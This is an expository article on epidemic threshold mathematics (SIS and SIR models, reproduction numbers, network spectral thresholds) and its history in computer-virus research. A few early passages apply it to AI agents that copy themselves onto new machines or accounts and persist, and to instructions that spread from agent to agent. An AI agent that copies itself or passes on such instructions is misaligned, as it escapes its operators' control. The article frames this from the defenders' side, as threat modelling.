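# Epidemic threshold models applied to self-copying software and AI agents

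## How epidemic models decide between spread and extinction

Epidemic threshold models are mathematical models used to predict whether something that spreads by copying itself will keep spreading or die out. The prediction depends on whether infected individuals cause new infections faster than they recover or die. Epidemiologists developed the models for infectious disease. Computer scientists applied them to computer viruses around 1990, and since 2024 researchers have applied them to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal.

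If copies of a program or an AI agent get loose, they may persist or die out, and one successful copy does not settle which. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents* that a population of agents grows only if additions outpace losses, and that agents drop out in ordinary ways: a computing budget runs out, a password stops working, or somebody notices the agent and shuts it down. Likewise, a computer virus spreads only if new infections outpace removals.

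Here, a replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself, whether a virus, a worm (a program that spreads over a network without a user's help), an AI agent together with its model, or an instruction that leads each agent that reads it to pass it on. A host is a machine, account or agent that a replicator can run on.

### Two models with the same threshold

The simplest models divide a fixed number of hosts into groups by condition. A cleaned host can catch the infection again in the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) but not in the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed). The symbols s, i and r stand for the fractions of hosts that are susceptible, infected and removed.

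Two rates drive both models. The infection rate, β, is the number of new infections that one infected host causes per day while all other hosts are susceptible. The removal rate, δ, is the chance per day that someone cleans, patches or shuts down an infected host, so an infection lasts 1/δ days on average. If hosts mix uniformly, a fraction s of an infected host's contacts lands on hosts that are still susceptible. New infections therefore appear at the rate βsi, and removals subtract δi. For the SIS model that gives

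di/dt = βsi − δi, with s = 1 − i,

and for the SIR model

ds/dt = −βsi, di/dt = βsi − δi, dr/dt = δi.

Kermack and McKendrick introduced the SIR equations in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927) and showed that no epidemic can start in a population below a certain density.

At the beginning of an outbreak nearly every host is susceptible. Setting s to 1 turns both models into the same equation, di/dt ≈ (β − δ)i, whose solution is

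i(t) ≈ i(0)·e^((β − δ)t).

The infected fraction grows exponentially if β is larger than δ and shrinks exponentially if it is smaller. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, a review of the field, write the condition as a ratio:

R = β/δ > 1.

An infected host causes β infections a day for an average of 1/δ days, so the reproduction number, R = β/δ, is the average number of new infections it causes when nearly all other hosts are uninfected. The epidemic threshold is R = 1. The derivation does not depend on what the replicator is. In the simplest case that Crawley and Tanaka consider, agents work independently, and the population grows when the expected number of additions per agent in some interval exceeds the chance of losing that agent in the same interval. This condition is equivalent to R > 1.

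Above the threshold the two models part ways. In the SIS model the infection keeps growing until it runs short of susceptible hosts, and then settles where new infections balance removals. Setting di/dt to zero gives β(1 − i) = δ, and hence

i* = 1 − 1/R.

In the endemic state, new infections balance recoveries. The SIR model has no such balance because removed hosts never become susceptible again. The infected fraction peaks when the susceptible fraction s has fallen to 1/R. After that, each infected host infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

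How many hosts does it reach before then? Dividing the equation for s by the equation for r cancels i and leaves ds/dr = −Rs, so s = s(0)·e^(−Rr). At the end no infected hosts remain and s = 1 − r. If almost everyone was susceptible at the start, the fraction z that the outbreak eventually reaches satisfies the final-size equation

1 − z = e^(−Rz).

Brauer (2011), in *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics*, traces this relation to Kermack and McKendrick, who did not write R explicitly. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives it by counting transmissions. If a fraction z of hosts becomes infected and each passes the infection on R times, the average host receives Rz transmissions. When these land independently in a large population, the chance that a host receives none is e^(−Rz). The hosts that receive none are the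 fraction 1 − z that escapes infection, so 1 − z = e^(−Rz).

No simple formula gives z, but repeated substitution finds it. For R = 4, a first guess of z = 1 gives 1 − e^(−4) = 0.982. Substituting that value gives 0.980, and further substitutions leave it there. About 2% of hosts escape infection, even though the infection began to decline when 25% were still susceptible, because the hosts already infected at the peak go on infecting others during the decline.

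Kermack and McKendrick wanted to know whether an epidemic stops only when it runs out of victims or when the germ weakens, two explanations then in common use. The mathematics requires neither. Their result also implies that outcomes are very sensitive near the threshold, which the two formulas make plain:

| R | Infected at any one time in the SIS endemic state | Ever infected in an SIR outbreak |
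|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | close to 0% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% |

Of the SIS and SIR models, only SIS allows an infection to persist in the strict sense. An SIR outbreak always ends, and R determines whether it is small or large.

### An illustration, and why R does not give the speed

In an invented example, a replicator spreads at β = 0.4 a day and owners remove it at δ = 0.1 a day, so an infection lasts ten days on average and R is 0.4/0.1 = 4. The early growth rate is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a day, so the number of infected hosts at first doubles every ln 2/0.3 ≈ 2.3 days. If cleaned hosts can be infected again, the infection levels off at 75% of hosts.

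If the owners react faster, so that δ = 0.5 and the average infection lasts two days, R falls to 0.8 and the infected fraction halves about every seven days. The outbreak still causes new infections as it dies out. A group of 100 infected hosts would cause 80 further infections, those 80 would cause 64, and so on, for an expected total of 400 more.

*Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), a paper from IBM's virus laboratory, shows both spread and extinction in simulations of 100 machines. When the infection rate was five times the removal rate, the virus spread until the number of infected machines levelled off. When the infection rate was 10% below the removal rate, the virus reached a few machines and disappeared.

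R has no unit of time, so it does not determine how fast an outbreak grows. Multiplying both rates in the illustration by 100 leaves R at 4 and does not change the endemic level or final size that follow from it, but the doubling time drops from 2.3 days to 33 minutes. Dividing both rates by 100 raises it to 231 days. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) explains that, for disease, R = 2 means infections double with each generation but does not specify how long a generation takes. In the SIR model, the early growth rate equals (R − 1) divided by the mean generation time, which is the average delay between one infection and the infections it causes.

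The growth rate alone also doesn't show how hard an outbreak is to stop. With β = 1.3 and δ = 1 a day, the doubling time is again 2.3 days, but R is only 1.3 and the SIS endemic level is 23% instead of 75%. A defender would see the same curve in the first week of either outbreak. Halting growth requires preventing a fraction 1 − 1/R of infections, which is three quarters in the earlier example but under a quarter in this one. Parag and colleagues therefore recommend reading R and the growth rate together.

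### What the terms stand for in software

The IBM group's model of computer viruses is close to the SIS model. A system is either infected or uninfected. Each day, an infected system has some probability of an infectious contact with another system, in those years usually through a shared diskette, and some probability that its user discovers the virus and cleans the machine, returning it to the uninfected pool. White and colleagues call these the virus's birth rate and death rate, which correspond to β and δ. The birth rate depends on how the virus works and on how often people exchange software, while the death rate depends on how soon somebody notices the virus.

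Counting AI agents takes more care. Crawley and Tanaka count active systems rather than machines or processes. Copying a model's parameters to a new computer adds nothing to the population until the copy runs and can help add further members. A controlling agent with several helper agents counts as one when they act as one system. An agent built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can run on any suitable hardware with enough computing power. An agent that reaches its model through a company's service stops working when the company closes the account, which gives defenders an extra way to raise δ.

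| Term | Virus or worm | AI agent that copies itself | Self-forwarding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Computer on which the program can run | Machine or account with enough computing power for the agent and its model | AI agent that reads messages |
| Infection | The program is running and can spread | A new copy is running and can make more copies | The agent has read the instruction and passes it on |
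| Removal | Cleaning or disconnecting the computer | Shutdown, loss of the account, or an exhausted budget | Erasing the instruction from the agent's memory, or stopping the agent |
| Protection of an uninfected host | Patching the flaw | Closing the route of access | Filtering incoming messages |

The last two rows of the table, cleaning infected hosts and patching uninfected ones, enter the equations in different places. Cleaning an infected host ends one infection early and so raises δ. If the cleaned machine still has the same flaw, it becomes susceptible again, as in the SIS model. If it is also patched, it joins the removed group, as in the SIR model. Patching an uninfected host moves it straight from the susceptible group to the removed group, so more of the replicator's attempts fail, but it has no effect on existing infections. *Modeling infection methods of computer malware in the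 presence of vaccinations* (Yom-Tov et al., 2019) treats this kind of protection as vaccination when fitting epidemic models to data on real malware.

In the illustration with R = 4, suppose defenders patch 80% of hosts, chosen at random, before the replicator arrives. An infected host then causes 0.08 infections a day instead of 0.4. R falls to 0.8, which is below the threshold and the same value as when owners raised the removal rate to 0.5. But hosts still stay infected for ten days on average, so the number of infected hosts falls by only about 2% a day. It takes 35 days to halve, compared with seven days with faster cleaning.

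### What the simple models assume

Kermack and McKendrick fitted their equations to weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906 and got a curve of roughly the right shape. They listed five assumptions behind it, including that all rats were equally susceptible and had an equal chance of infection, and remarked that "None of these assumptions are strictly fulfilled". They warned readers not to deduce the actual rates from the fit. The same warning applies to software. Even if a curve fits a smooth rise and fall in infected machines, its β and δ may not be the real rates.

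One of the five assumptions that matter most for self-copying software is uniform mixing, in which every host is equally likely to contact every other. A worm that picks network addresses at random comes close to this, but a virus that spreads among colleagues does not. White and colleagues found that when people share software locally, the number of infections can grow at a roughly constant pace instead of exponentially. On a network, where β is a rate per link, an uneven pattern of links can also shift the threshold.

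The models also hold β and δ constant, which means that the removal rate does not depend on how long a host has been infected and that neither rate drifts over the months. The timing of infections can change the doubling time substantially. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, gives the formula R = e^(gT) for the case in which every infection follows its predecessor after exactly the same delay, where g is the growth rate and T is the delay. With R = 4 and a delay of ten days, the doubling time is five days, whereas the constant-rate model gives 2.3 days for the same R and average delay. The Brain virus of 1987 is an example of drift. It spread when people started their computers from diskettes. White and colleagues report that once most computers started from hard disks, the virus had few chances to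 spread and became rare, although nobody had changed it.

These equations assume a single type of host, so one pair of rates has to represent both the servers that run all day and the laptops that are mostly off in real populations.

The equations track averages, so they also require large numbers. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues note that when few hosts are infected, chance can end an outbreak even with R above 1. In a finite network, chance eventually ends every SIS infection. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009) calculate in *Virus Spread in Networks* that above the threshold, extinction in a large, densely linked network takes so long that it never happens in practice, so "endemic" is still a fair description.

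Finally, the models assume that the replicator does not change as it spreads. This is reasonable for a virus whose code nobody rewrites, but much less so for AI agents, which may try a different approach after a failure or learn from what other copies have found. Crawley and Tanaka relax the assumption by letting the chance of success rise with the number of cooperating agents. In their model, a population can shrink when it is small and grow when it is large, even if the individual agents stay the same.

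## The first epidemic models of computer viruses, 1988 to 1995

Before anyone modelled computer viruses as epidemics, Cohen (1987) defined a virus by its ability to attach itself to other programs and turn them into viruses, and linked the danger to how widely people shared programs. William Murray proposed borrowing the methods of epidemiology in *The application of epidemiology to computer viruses* (1988), and Gleissner published *A mathematical theory for the spread of computer viruses* in 1989. In their later review, *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, Serazzi and Zanero credit Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM with the first complete application of epidemic mathematics, in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991).

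### Computers as nodes, software exchange as links

Kephart and White started from the SIS model but dropped its usual assumptions of uniform mixing and symmetry. Uniform mixing was unrealistic because, as Serazzi and Zanero explain, most people exchanged programs within nearly closed groups. Transmission was also asymmetric, since software flowed mainly from dealers and distributors to final users. An infection at a distributor could therefore spread to many more machines than an infection on a home computer could.

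In the 1991 model, each computer is a node, and a directed link runs from computer A to computer B if software passes from A to B. An infected computer infects each computer it links to at rate β and loses its infection at rate δ, as in the SIS model.

The threshold follows from counting links. Suppose each computer has about k incoming and k outgoing links, and a fraction i of all computers is infected. A susceptible computer then has about ki infected computers linked to it and catches the virus at the rate βki. Since a fraction 1 − i is susceptible,

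di/dt = βk·i(1 − i) − δi.

This is the ordinary SIS equation with βk in place of β. The reproduction number is R = βk/δ, and the virus can spread if β/δ exceeds 1/k. Van Mieghem and colleagues later used a similar averaging method to show that, for an arbitrary two-way network, the spectral radius replaces k in the threshold. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records the links.

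With the invented values β = 0.05 a day per link, k = 8 and δ = 0.1 a day, R is 4 and infection levels off at 75% of computers, as in the earlier illustration. If users cut their exchange partners from eight to two, R falls to 1 even if they detect the virus no faster.

The equation still uses an average, which works well when every computer has many links. Kephart and White also studied sparse graphs, in which each computer has only a few. In these graphs, the virus spread more slowly and was more likely to cause no epidemic. One reason is that an infected computer's few neighbours are soon mostly infected, so further contacts rarely infect a new computer. Another is that some computers have no outgoing links, so an infection that starts on one of them cannot spread. In a random graph with an average of two outgoing links per computer, about 14% of computers have none.

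In a local graph, two computers that both exchange software with a third are likely to exchange software with each other, so the virus often reaches computers that already have it. An extreme case is a row of computers where each exchanges diskettes only with its immediate neighbors. If nobody removes the virus, the infected stretch grows only at its two ends, so the number of infected computers rises roughly linearly, even though each one remains as infectious as before.

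### Counting incidents at IBM

To compare the theory with real viruses, IBM's researchers recorded infections as they happened in a fixed population of several hundred thousand PCs. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992), Kephart and White describe the population as international but weighted towards the United States, and typical of large companies that used anti-virus software, trained their staff and reported infections to a central office. For each incident, the researchers recorded the date, place, virus and number of PCs infected.

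An incident began when a virus entered an organization from outside, and it included every infection that followed from that entry. If an incomplete clean-up let the virus spread again, the new infections counted as part of the original incident. If someone detected an infected diskette before it reached a PC, the incident had size zero. Surveys of the time confused the number of incidents with their size, but this definition separated them. The number depended mainly on how common the virus was outside the organization, while the size depended on how well it spread inside.

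The sizes were small and shrank further once the companies had their anti-virus measures in place:

| | While measures were being introduced | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Average PCs infected per incident | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Incidents that reached at most one PC | 63% | 80% |
| Incidents that reached more than five PCs | 12% | 2.5% |
| Share of all infected PCs in those larger incidents | 59% | 19% |

Kephart and White concluded that the companies were below the epidemic threshold and that new viruses kept arriving from outside. The average incident sizes, 3.4 and 1.6 PCs, give a rough estimate of how far below the threshold they were. If every incident starts with one infected PC and R is less than 1, the expected total is 1/(1 − R) PCs, so these averages correspond to R of about 0.7 and 0.4. The true values were probably somewhat higher, because incidents of size zero pull the averages down. The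 conclusion is also supported by the fact that incidents involving uncommon viruses rarely clustered in time or place, as they would have if the viruses had been passing between parts of a company.

If most incidents came from outside, their number could indicate how common viruses were in the outside world. By 1992 IBM had collected more than 700 viruses, but only 15% to 20% of them had appeared in the sample, most only once or twice. Ten viruses caused 69% of the incidents in 1991. White and colleagues report that the share of known viruses ever seen in an incident fell below 10% by 1995, while the collection grew into the thousands.

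### Slow growth and low plateaus

These counts contradicted a prediction by Peter Tippett, another virus researcher, that each virus would multiply exponentially until it had reached about 20% of computers. Kephart and White found that for most of the viruses that were becoming more common, a straight line fitted at least as well as an exponential curve. They also showed how a few early figures could mislead. An exponential curve with a doubling time of 4.7 months fitted the total number of incidents in the first three quarters of 1990 very well. It implied a ninefold rise between the third quarter of 1990 and the end of 1991, but the actual rise was 2.5-fold. In *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*, Solomon objected to press reports of even shorter doubling times. These tended to come from a curve drawn through two points, one of which was a guess about when a single copy of a single virus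 existed.

The total was in any case the wrong quantity for an epidemic model. It rose partly because individual viruses spread and partly because people kept writing new ones, which an infection rate doesn't describe.

In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White argued that few known viruses appeared in incidents partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. They argued that viruses above the threshold spread more slowly than exponentially because people exchanged software locally. Kephart, White and Chess presented the same findings to a wider engineering readership in *Computers and epidemiology* (1993).

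The second explanation accounts for the shape of the growth curve, but not for where it levelled off. Because the endemic level in the simple SIS model rises steeply above the threshold, a virus that settles on 1% of computers must have an R of about 1.01. It would be a strange coincidence if many different viruses all had an R just above 1. In *Fighting Computer Viruses* (1997), Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues in the IBM group later called the simple model inadequate because many viruses persisted steadily at a small fraction of the population. Their simulations with local contact reproduced the slow start. Sparse sharing also lowered the plateau, "but not by enough to explain the data."

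Local exchange was also more an assumption than a measurement. Kephart and White had wanted to know who exchanged diskettes with whom and how often, but they doubted that people could report this accurately, and direct observation was expensive. The incident records did not show who exchanged software with whom, so local models match the slow growth only qualitatively.

### The kill signal

One way to keep the plateau of infections low is to make removals spread too. In their 1991 paper, Kephart and White proposed a "kill signal", a warning that a computer sends to every computer it is linked to when it discovers that it is infected. Based on preliminary work, they suggested that this "may be one of the most powerful means for thwarting epidemics", in a passage quoted in Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses*.

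The effect appears even in a crude version of the model. Suppose that a warned computer checks itself at once and removes any virus, but sends no warning of its own. An infected computer has about ki infected computers linked to it, and each of them discovers its infection at the rate δ. Warnings therefore add δki to the removal rate, and the infection levels off when

βk(1 − i) = δ(1 + ki).

With the invented values used above (β = 0.05, k = 8 and δ = 0.1), the plateau drops from 75% to 25%, even though users discover infections on their own no faster than before. The extra removal rate rises with the number of infections, so it limits a large outbreak.

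In this calculation, infections are assumed to be scattered at random, so a rare virus triggers almost no warnings and R is unchanged. Real infections are clustered, because a newly infected computer has at least one neighbour that recently had the virus, the one that infected it. A warning is therefore likely to reach an infected computer even early in an outbreak. If each warned computer that finds the virus also warns its own neighbours, one discovery can clear a whole chain of infections. If the same number of computers were checked at random, most would be clean.

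*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* suggests this mechanism as a possible reason so few machines in well-protected businesses were infected. The companies in the sample relied on people to carry it out. Staff reported a virus to a central office, which was supposed to quickly remove that infection and any connected with it. The average incident size halved, as one would expect from such a policy. But the companies introduced anti-virus software, training and central reporting together, and there was no comparison group, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from checking neighbours. By 1997 the IBM group had a prototype that automated the process. A central computer analysed a new virus and sent the cure to neighbouring machines on the network, and each machine then checked itself.

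### How changes in computers changed the viruses

Local exchange and neighbour checks help explain how common a virus became, but White and colleagues found another cause for the large swings of the early 1990s. Jerusalem, a virus that infected program files, had levelled off by the end of 1990. It declined after 1991, and the researchers saw only five incidents in 1994. Other file viruses also declined, from about half of all incidents to a small minority. Boot viruses, which infected the start-up area of disks, rose to nearly 90% of incidents in the second quarter of 1995.

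White and colleagues attributed the decline in file viruses to Windows 3.0 and 3.1. In laboratory tests, Windows often failed to start on a machine with an active file virus. The owner then had to repair or reinstall the system, which removed the virus even if no one knew it was there. Most boot viruses let Windows run normally and went on copying themselves to diskettes. In terms of the model, Windows raised δ for file viruses and left it almost unchanged for boot viruses. White and colleagues, who made anti-virus software themselves, rejected improvements in that software as the explanation. Even older programs detected all the common viruses, so boot viruses should have declined too.

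The Stoned virus declined because its β fell. It began on 5.25-inch diskettes and could copy itself only to diskettes in a computer's first drive, so fewer computers could pass it on as manufacturers moved to 3.5-inch first drives. Kephart and colleagues report that Windows 95 later blocked most boot viruses and warned users about many of the changes these viruses made, and boot viruses declined steeply. Macro viruses, which travel inside documents, flourished in the same period because people exchanged documents much more often than programs. Concept, the first macro virus seen in real incidents, appeared late in 1995 and was the most common virus in the world by 1997.

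The Windows explanation also passed a modest test. In 1994 the same researchers predicted that file viruses would keep declining and that some boot viruses that were still rare would become common. A year later, two of those boot viruses, AntiEXE and AntiCMOS, were among the five most common viruses.

### Why a virus might be rare

AntiEXE and AntiCMOS also show that rarity is weak evidence that a virus is below the threshold. A count made early in 1994 would have placed both among the unsuccessful viruses. Even Form, which became the most common virus in the world, was first recorded more than a year before its prevalence began to rise significantly. By 1995 three or four new viruses were appearing each day, so many of the viruses missing from the incident records had had little time to spread.

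Other viruses may never have had a chance to spread. If an author gives a virus to a collector and nobody releases it, it will be absent from the records whatever its β and δ. A virus that is released once can also die out by chance, even with R above 1. The case for a low R is much stronger for the small incidents inside companies, where the virus is known to have entered and then failed to spread, and for Jerusalem, which had been common and then declined. The 1993 claim leaves room for these other explanations, since it gives the threshold as only part of the reason.

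What people observed also depended on where and how they looked. In 1991 the IBM sample contained 35 different viruses in North America and 69 elsewhere, so a virus could be absent from one region and active in another. Poor reporting was a problem in surveys but is a less likely explanation within the sample, where staff had software to identify known viruses and a place to report them. Kephart and White calculated a rate of 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs for 1990 from a survey by the market research firm Dataquest. This was about a third of the rate in their own records, and they suspected that respondents had forgotten some incidents.

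Even in good records, the number of virus incidents depends on how hard people look for them. In early 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on 6 March. White and colleagues describe a rush to buy anti-virus software and a record peak in reported incidents during the two weeks before that date. People found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. Incident reports rose because people were finding existing infections, not because the viruses were spreading faster, and then fell for a few months.

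Incident counts can show whether a virus is becoming more or less common, as long as organizations' boundary defences and checking habits stay about the same. Incident sizes can show whether the virus sustains itself inside an organization. Neither measure gives the infection rate β and the cure rate δ separately. Incidents are recorded when someone discovers the virus, and the date a particular PC was infected is usually unknown. Without that date, δ can't be calculated from how long PCs stay infected, and a slow rise in incidents could come from a virus that spreads rarely and lasts for months or from one that spreads often and is soon removed.

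## Why the threshold depends on the network, and when it vanishes

The simple SIS model can explain the low, steady prevalence in the IBM records only if many viruses all happened to have an R just above 1. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) proposed an explanation based on the network's structure. If a few computers have far more links than the rest, an infection can persist even when it rarely passes along any one link, though it then infects very few computers at any time.

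### The virus lifetimes behind the proposal

The two physicists started from reports that the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin* collected between February 1996 and March 2000. For 814 viruses, they calculated the share still in circulation at each age. Many viruses disappeared within two months. After that, the share fell exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and six to nine months for file viruses. Viruses survived long after anti-virus companies had a remedy, which was usually available within days or weeks of the first report.

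These lifetimes are probably underestimates, because the sample included only viruses that both appeared and disappeared within the four years. More seriously, the reports did not show who had infected whom, so Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred the network. They assumed that contacts between users were as uneven as the links of the Internet, since many viruses travelled as email attachments. They applied the same assumption to viruses carried on diskettes because all the types had similar survival curves. The data therefore motivated the model but did not test its main assumption. Changes in operating systems could also have ended many of these viruses.

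### A threshold that depends on the spread of degrees

A node's degree, k, is its number of links. Let P(k) be the fraction of nodes with degree k, and i_k the fraction of those nodes that are infected. Let Θ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. A susceptible node with k links catches the infection at the rate βkΘ, so

di_k/dt = βk(1 − i_k)Θ − δi_k.

Links lead to well-connected nodes more often than to others. A node with 400 links is at the end of 100 times as many links as a node with four. The chance that a link leads to a node of degree k is therefore kP(k)/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree, and

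Θ = Σ kP(k)i_k / ⟨k⟩.

At the start of an outbreak nearly every node is susceptible, so 1 − i_k is close to 1. Multiplying the first equation by kP(k)/⟨k⟩ and adding up over all degrees gives

dΘ/dt ≈ (β⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − δ)Θ,

where ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. The infection grows if

β/δ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩.

In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive this degree-based mean-field threshold from the condition for an endemic state. The degree enters twice because a well-connected node both catches and transmits the infection more often. If every node has the same degree k, the threshold reduces to Kephart and White's 1/k.

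A small share of highly connected nodes can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose that 99% of a network's nodes have degree 4 and 1% are hubs with degree 400, with links placed at random. The mean degree is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 400 = 7.96. The mean squared degree is 0.99 × 16 + 0.01 × 160,000 ≈ 1,616, almost all of it due to the hubs. The threshold is 7.96/1,616 ≈ 0.005. If every node had degree 8 instead, the threshold would be 1/8 = 0.125, about 25 times as high.

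Crossing the lower threshold does not lead to a large infection. At β/δ = 0.01, twice the threshold, the equations give an endemic state in which 51% of hubs and 1% of ordinary nodes are infected, for a total of 1.5% of the network. In a network where every node has the same degree, an infection at twice its threshold settles at 50% of nodes.

In a scale-free network, P(k) is proportional to k^(−α), with exponent α. The mean squared degree is a sum of terms proportional to k^(2−α). If α is 3 or less, this sum grows without limit as the network grows and larger hubs appear. It grows like the square root of the largest degree when α = 2.5, and like its logarithm when α = 3. The mean degree stays finite if α is above 2, so for α above 2 and up to 3, the threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ falls to zero as the network becomes infinite. For α above 3, the formula gives a positive threshold, but later work showed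 that the formula is wrong in that range for SIS infections.

### How low the infection stays

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated the SIS model on networks of 1,000 to 8.5 million nodes, built by adding nodes one at a time and linking each to three existing nodes, with a preference for nodes that already had many links. This procedure gives an exponent of 3 and a mean degree of 6. They infected half of the nodes and waited for the infection to level off. No threshold appeared. The infected fraction shrank smoothly as β/δ fell, close to the mean-field prediction

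i* ≈ 2e^(−δ/(mβ)),

where m = 3 is the smallest degree. For comparison, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (2001), ran the same process on a network with a mean degree of 6 and nearly equal degrees. It had a clear threshold at 0.164, against a predicted 1/6 ≈ 0.167.

The formula largely removes the coincidence that had troubled the IBM group. In the network with equal degrees, the infected share of computers settles between 0.1% and 1% only if β/δ is between 0.1668 and 0.1684, a range whose highest value is about 1% above its lowest. In the scale-free network, the range is 0.044 to 0.063, and the highest value is 43% above the lowest. Infections from a single node also grew more slowly than exponentially, as real viruses had.

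The two physicists concluded that their picture "fits perfectly with the observation from real data", and noted that the Internet's exponent was about 2.5. But the extremely low prevalence applies to an exponent of exactly 3. In their longer paper, they show that for an exponent of 2.5 the infected fraction falls only as (β/δ)². With m = 3 and β/δ = 0.01, the mean-field equations for an infinite network give about 0.6% infected at an exponent of 2.5, and fewer than one node in a trillion at an exponent of 3. Either exponent allows low prevalence without fine tuning, but the model can't predict prevalence precisely unless the exponent is known. Whether computer networks have power-law degrees at all is a separate empirical question.

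### The threshold of one particular network

The formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ treats all networks with the same degrees alike. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), extending a conference paper of 2003, derived a threshold for any fixed network with two-way links. They followed the probability p_j that each node j is infected. In a short time step, an infected node stays infected with probability 1 − δ, and each infected neighbour transmits with probability β. When infections are rare,

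p_j(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ)p_j(t) + β × (sum of p(t) over the neighbours of j).

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. With it, the equations for all nodes become p(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]p(t), where I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies p by the same matrix, so its largest eigenvalue determines growth in the long run. That eigenvalue is 1 − δ + βΛ, where Λ is the spectral radius of A. It is below 1, and the infection dies out, if

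β/δ < 1/Λ.

Λ measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies with each step. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives the same condition by summing all possible infection paths, a sum that is finite only below 1/Λ. It also notes that Λ cannot exceed the largest degree.

Chakrabarti and colleagues measured Λ for six networks. The third column of the table shows the threshold each network would have if all its nodes had the mean degree.

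| Network | Nodes | 1/(mean degree) | 1/Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 256 | 0.130 | 0.115 |
| Artificial power-law network, exponent 3 | 3,000 | 0.251 | 0.087 |
| Star: one hub with 10,000 neighbours | 10,001 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| Map of the networks that make up the Internet | 11,461 | 0.175 | 0.013 |
| Email contacts of Enron employees | 33,696 | 0.047 | 0.008 |
| Email within a research institution | 1,049 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

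Using the average degree overestimates the threshold about 13-fold on the Internet map, but makes little difference within the research institution, where people had about 70 contacts on average. In simulations that began with every node infected, infections died out below 1/Λ and were still present above it after as many as 10,000 steps.

The degree-based formula gave the same threshold as 1/Λ for the random and artificial power-law networks, but was too low for the Internet map and the star. For the star it gave 0.0002, one fiftieth of 1/Λ. The formula assumes random wiring, which would link hubs to one another, but a star has only one hub, and the hub's neighbours have no other links. *Competing activation mechanisms in epidemics on networks* (2011) also found that 1/Λ was much larger than the degree-based value on an Internet map, and attributed the gap to a very large hub and a tendency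 of well-connected nodes to link to poorly connected ones.

The threshold also depends on which nodes are linked, as the invented network with 1% hubs shows. With random links, about half of a hub's 400 links lead to other hubs, Λ is about 203 and the threshold is 0.005. The network can be rewired so that every node keeps its degree, but each hub has only four links to other hubs and each ordinary node links only to hubs. An infection must then pass through an ordinary node on nearly every second step, so Λ falls to about 42 and the threshold rises to 0.024. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*, a review, describes work arguing that a highly structured class of scale-free networks has a positive threshold even at infinite size.

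### What the proofs cover

Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that 1/Λ is the threshold of their equations. The equations are an approximation, because they treat the infections of neighbouring nodes as independent. In reality, a node's neighbours are more likely to be infected if the node is, since it may have infected them or caught the infection from them.

Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (2005), removed the assumption for one direction of the claim. They compared the SIS infection with a simpler process that counts every transmission, including those that reach nodes already infected. The simpler process never has fewer infections, so when it dies out the real one has died out too. If β/δ < 1/Λ in a network of n nodes, the expected time to extinction is at most

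(1 + ln n)/(δ − βΛ).

For example, if all of a million hosts start out infected, infections last ten days on average, and βΛ/δ is 0.8, the infection takes at most about 740 days on average to disappear, whatever the network looks like.

Proving that an infection will survive for a long time is harder than proving that it will die out quickly. Ganesh and colleagues did it using the number of links that lead out of a group of infected nodes. If β times the outgoing links per infected node exceeds δ for every group up to some size, infected groups below that size tend to grow, and the expected survival time rises exponentially with that size. The thresholds for long survival and fast extinction nearly meet in a network where every node links to every other, but they are far apart in star and power-law networks.

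The true threshold can be higher than 1/Λ, as it is for a star with n outer nodes. The star's spectral radius is √n, so the approximate threshold is 1/√n. Ganesh and colleagues proved that if β/δ = c/√n for any fixed c, even one far above 1, the expected time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of n. Long survival requires β/δ to exceed 1/√n by a factor that grows as a power of n. This is consistent with the simulations of the 10,000-neighbour star. The bound on the extinction time increases roughly as e^(c²), which is about nine million for c = 4, so an infection can easily outlast 10,000 steps.

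Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2008), in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, studied how many hosts an infection ever reaches in the SIR model. In the basic version, each infected host has one chance to infect each neighbour, with success probability q, and is then removed. If qΛ < 1 and the outbreak starts from one host, the expected number of hosts ever infected is at most √n/(1 − qΛ). In a network of a million hosts with qΛ = 0.8, this bound is 5,000 hosts, or 0.5%. The result also holds when infections last for random times. With a constant infection rate β across each link and a constant removal rate δ, q = β/(β + δ).

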